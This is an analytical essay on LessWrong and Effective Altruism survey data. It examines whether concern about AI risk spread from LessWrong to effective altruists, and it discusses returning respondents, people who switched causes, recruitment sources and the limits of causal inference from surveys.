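The LessWrong surveys show no upward trend in the share of people choosing unfriendly AI. Among those who chose one of the eight listed disasters, 18.3% chose it in 2011 and 17.6% in 2016. Concern could still have grown, since the question recorded only each person's first choice. But if LessWrong readers' views were roughly stable, any convergence must have come from effective altruists' views moving towards theirs.

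The EA Surveys can't confirm a move toward AI risk within the period because no two of them are comparable. The 2014 survey used tick boxes, the 2015 survey used graded priorities, and there was no survey in 2016.

### The same people, year after year

In 2013, 39% of LessWrong survey respondents had taken an earlier survey, and in 2014 about half had. The 5,424 responses to the four surveys from 2011 to 2014 therefore came from roughly 3,500 people, counting the 1,090 respondents of 2011 and the first-time respondents of each later year (about 700, 1,000 and 750).

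Agreement between survey years is weaker confirmation than it seems. If people who cared about the distant future were overrepresented in the 2013 survey, and many of them took the survey again in 2014, both years' results would have the same bias.

Answers from people who took more than one survey can also show directly whether their views changed. But this requires matching each person's answers across surveys, and the published totals combine returning respondents with new ones.

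Unfriendly AI's share, for example, rose from 15.4% in 2013 to 17.6% in 2014. Suppose that half of those who answered in 2014 were returning, and that 15.4% of them chose AI, as in the previous year. The newcomers must then have chosen it at a rate of 19.8%:

0.5 × 15.4% + 0.5 × 19.8% = 17.6%

The total fits equally well if the newcomers were at 15.4% and the returning respondents at 19.8%. If the newcomers had the higher figure, AI gained because different people arrived. If the returning respondents did, it gained because people changed their minds. The public 2014 file records who had taken an earlier survey, so anyone could compare the two groups.

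The proportion of returning respondents has kept changing. It was 25% among the only 186 people covered by *2022 Survey Results* and 52% among the 279 respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey. That change alone could produce a difference between the two years' results.

### Changed minds, new arrivals and departures

The same problem affects the EA Surveys. Suppose 20 of a movement's 100 members put AI first, and a few years later 70 of its 200 members do. The share has risen from 20% to 35%, and at least three different histories could explain the rise.

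| What happened | Original members who stayed | Of these, AI first | New members | Of these, AI first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members changed their minds | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 70 of 200 |
| New members already favoured AI | 100 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 70 of 200 |
| Members who preferred other causes left | 40 | 20 | 160 | 50 | 70 of 200 |

In the top row, 30 people were persuaded to prioritize AI risk, and the newcomers had the same mix of views as the original members. Nobody in the other two rows changed their mind. In the bottom row, 60 people who preferred other causes left, perhaps because they disliked the movement's direction.

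The best evidence that some effective altruists changed their minds comes from the 184 people whom Hurford and Barnett matched between the 2015 and 2017 EA Surveys. The reported percentages correspond to about 36 people who raised AI to the top or near the top of their priorities and seven who moved it down from there. If moves in each direction had been equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 100,000 times. Hurford and Barnett also compared people who had joined in different years and found a similar shift away from global poverty. That comparison covers more people, but it can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because it uses each person's answers only once.

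The matched group was only about 8% of the effective altruists in the 2015 survey, and it includes only people who stayed interested enough to answer twice. Anyone who left because the movement talked too much about AI would be missing. Building a larger group was hard. In the comments on McGeoch and Hurford's 2017 methods report, Hurford wrote that the team had emailed everyone who had left an address in an earlier survey. Only three people completed the new survey through those emails, although other past participants evidently found it in other ways.

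### People who changed cause

In 2019 the survey team asked people directly whether they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they first became involved. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports that 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said yes. Global poverty was the most common earlier cause, named in 57% of the answers that described one, followed by climate change with 11%.

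Respondents also had to choose one broad area, and 41% chose the long-term future, which includes AI. Among the 42% who had changed cause, 53% chose it. About 22% of all respondents (0.42 × 0.53) had therefore changed cause and now favoured the long-term future, while about 19% favoured it without having changed. Its support came about equally from people who had changed their minds and people who arrived with that priority.

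Some people moved in the other direction, but not enough to cancel this out. Poverty and climate change account for 68% of the earlier causes, so at most about a third of those who switched could have started with AI or another long-term cause, while more than half ended with one.

These figures treat the long-term future as a single area, so someone who moved from nuclear security to AI would count as having changed cause without leaving that area. They again leave out people who left the movement. Timing is a bigger problem for the historical claim, because most of the changes probably happened after the period in question. People who had changed cause had been involved for an average of 3.6 years, so the typical one joined around the start of 2016.

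### AI rose while LessWrong's share fell

Later EA Surveys at least show the direction of change. The recruitment report of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 9.6% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong. *EA Survey 2022* lists LessWrong among the sources that had become less common, and AI was one of that survey's three highest-rated causes. Pedersen and Moss report that by 2024 AI had tied with global health and poverty for first place, though more respondents considered AI a top priority (35% against 30%).

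| EA Survey | First heard of the movement through LessWrong | AI's place among the causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20% | Top priority for at most 9.4%; poverty clearly first |
| 2018 | 12% | Second by number of top-priority ratings |
| 2019 | 9.6% | Third, after poverty and climate change |
| 2022 | Lower than in earlier years | In the top group, with poverty and biosecurity |
| 2024 | Under 10% | Tied for first; top priority for 35% |

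The two columns mostly moved in opposite directions, so a growing share of recruits from LessWrong can't explain AI's later rise. LessWrong may still have mattered a great deal through the people it had already brought into the movement, or through organisations and writers who took up its ideas.

LessWrong's share fell partly because far fewer respondents reached the survey through LessWrong's link. People also continued to find effective altruism through other rationalist writing. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. Excluding respondents who reached the survey through Astral Codex Ten, the share was 4.6%.

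Changes in who answered the surveys could also explain part of AI's rise. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than less engaged ones did, so if mainly less engaged people dropped out, AI's average rating would have risen even if nobody changed their mind. This could explain some of the change between those two surveys, but it is much less likely to explain a rise from under 10% to 35% in nine years.

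The LessWrong surveys are a poorer guide to recent years. The 2024 results include respondents' estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe, but not which disaster they thought most likely, so they do not extend the series on unfriendly AI that began in 2011. Respondents did expect advanced AI much sooner, with a median date for the Singularity of 2040, compared with 2090 in 2014. Of the 2024 respondents, 24% said they belonged to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and another 29% said "sorta".

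The same "sorta" option makes the recent overlap hard to compare with the earlier figures. In 2016, when the choice was yes or no, 39% identified as effective altruists. In 2024, 26% of those who answered considered themselves members of the effective altruism community and 31% said "sorta". Depending on how the "sorta" group would have answered a yes-or-no question, the 2024 figure could have been anywhere from 26% to 57%, so the overlap could have fallen by as much as a third or grown by almost half.

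In Astral Codex Ten's 2025 reader survey, 12% of about 5,500 people identified as effective altruists and 33% chose the middle option, "sorta". The share counted as effective altruists is therefore 12% or about 45%, depending on whether the middle option is included.

### Did the influence run from LessWrong?

People who came to effective altruism through LessWrong were much more likely to support work on AI. In the 2018 EA Survey, 26% of AI supporters had first heard of the movement there, compared with 12% of the whole sample. These shares also show how much likelier LessWrong recruits were than other respondents to support AI:

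(26 ÷ 12) ÷ (74 ÷ 88) ≈ 2.6

The first bracket compares support among LessWrong recruits with average support, and the second does the same for everyone else. LessWrong recruits were about 2.6 times as likely to support AI. But LessWrong was not the main entry point even for AI supporters, 74% of whom had first heard of the movement elsewhere.

The difference remained when Rethink Priorities controlled for other characteristics in the 2019 survey. It estimated that a LessWrong member's odds of making AI a top priority were 2.5 times those of a non-member (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). Members were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future when they had to pick one area. Rethink Priorities urged caution because its models explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in people's answers. Factors the survey didn't record evidently account for much of why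 people choose a cause.

None of this establishes that reading LessWrong made people worry about AI. Someone who already worries about AI has a good reason to read LessWrong, and would then appear in the data as a LessWrong member who supports AI work. The statistical controls can't rule this out, because the survey did not record what people believed before they found the site.

Outside events may also have changed views on AI risk in both communities at once. *Timeline of effective altruism* records that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, was founded in March 2014. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that advanced AI could be an existential risk, came out a few months later. If an effective altruist became concerned about AI after reading Bostrom in 2014 and started reading LessWrong in 2015, their answers to a survey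 that asked only about current views and membership would look like evidence of the site's influence.

LessWrong very likely had some influence on effective altruists' support for AI as a cause. Its readers were discussing AI before effective altruism had a name, and many more people seem to have moved from LessWrong to effective altruism than the other way round. Even in 2024, only 5% of respondents to the LessWrong survey had found the site through an effective altruist one. But this evidence doesn't show how much of the support for AI depended on LessWrong's influence.

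A better test would have been to ask new effective altruists about AI in the month they joined and again two years later. If LessWrong recruits had favoured AI from the start and other people had moved towards it after meeting them, that would be strong evidence of the recruits' influence. The people who switched causes fit that pattern, and the 2019 survey found that highly engaged members were more likely to have switched. But friends from LessWrong, an adviser at 80,000 Hours or a book could each have persuaded them.

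### How later analysts have used the early figures

People inside the two communities produced much of the later analysis of these data. In a December 2012 post listed in *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts, Peter Hurford, who now writes as Peter Wildeford, used LessWrong data to examine whether people's ethical theories affected their behaviour. Less than two years later he was leading the analysis of the first EA Survey. His work in both is slight but direct evidence that the communities shared members before any survey measured the overlap.

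Pedersen and Moss use the early results carefully. Their trend for cause ratings starts in 2015, so it leaves out the tick-box answers of 2014, which would have made support for AI seem to collapse in a single year. They call 2015 the year of "the first EA Survey", although there was one in 2014. The mistake doesn't affect their trend, but a reader who relied on that date would miss 2014, the only year before 2017 in which both communities held a survey.

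The trend figures for how people first heard of effective altruism need more care. The series that accompanies the 2024 EA Survey puts LessWrong's share for 2014 at 39.1%. The original report gives 255 people, which is 31% of all the effective altruists in the survey or 34% of those who answered the question. If the later figure still refers to 255 people, its base is only about 650, so the analysts must have left out roughly 90 people who had answered. This may be because they combined and removed some answer categories to make the years comparable. LessWrong's share falls steeply from any of these figures, but the size of the drop depends on which are compared. From 39.1% for 2014 to the published 20% for 2015, it is 19 points. Counting only people who answered the question in each year, it is about nine.

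### Records that could fill the gaps

Forum archives could provide evidence for the years without suitable survey questions. LessWrong has dated posts and comments going back to 2009, and the Effective Altruism Forum has them from 2014. A researcher could count the accounts active on both sites each month and measure how much of each site's discussion was about AI. This would not depend on people remembering when they joined or volunteering for a questionnaire. But the count would miss people who read without posting, and some people who use different names on the two sites. The amount of discussion would also be an unreliable measure of concern, because a heated argument about AI can produce hundreds of comments from people who think the danger is exaggerated.

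Grant databases could show when money began to move towards AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Good Ventures, published its grants with dates, amounts and cause areas. These would show the priorities of a few decision-makers with very large budgets, and those priorities might have changed years before or after ordinary members' did. MIRI's tax filings and lists of major donors would also help date the change in funding, using a recipient's records.

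Lists of conference speakers, workshop participants and early employees could help trace influence, because they show who met whom and when. A researcher could then look for people who began writing about AI after such a meeting, and check their earlier posts to see whether they already held the same view.
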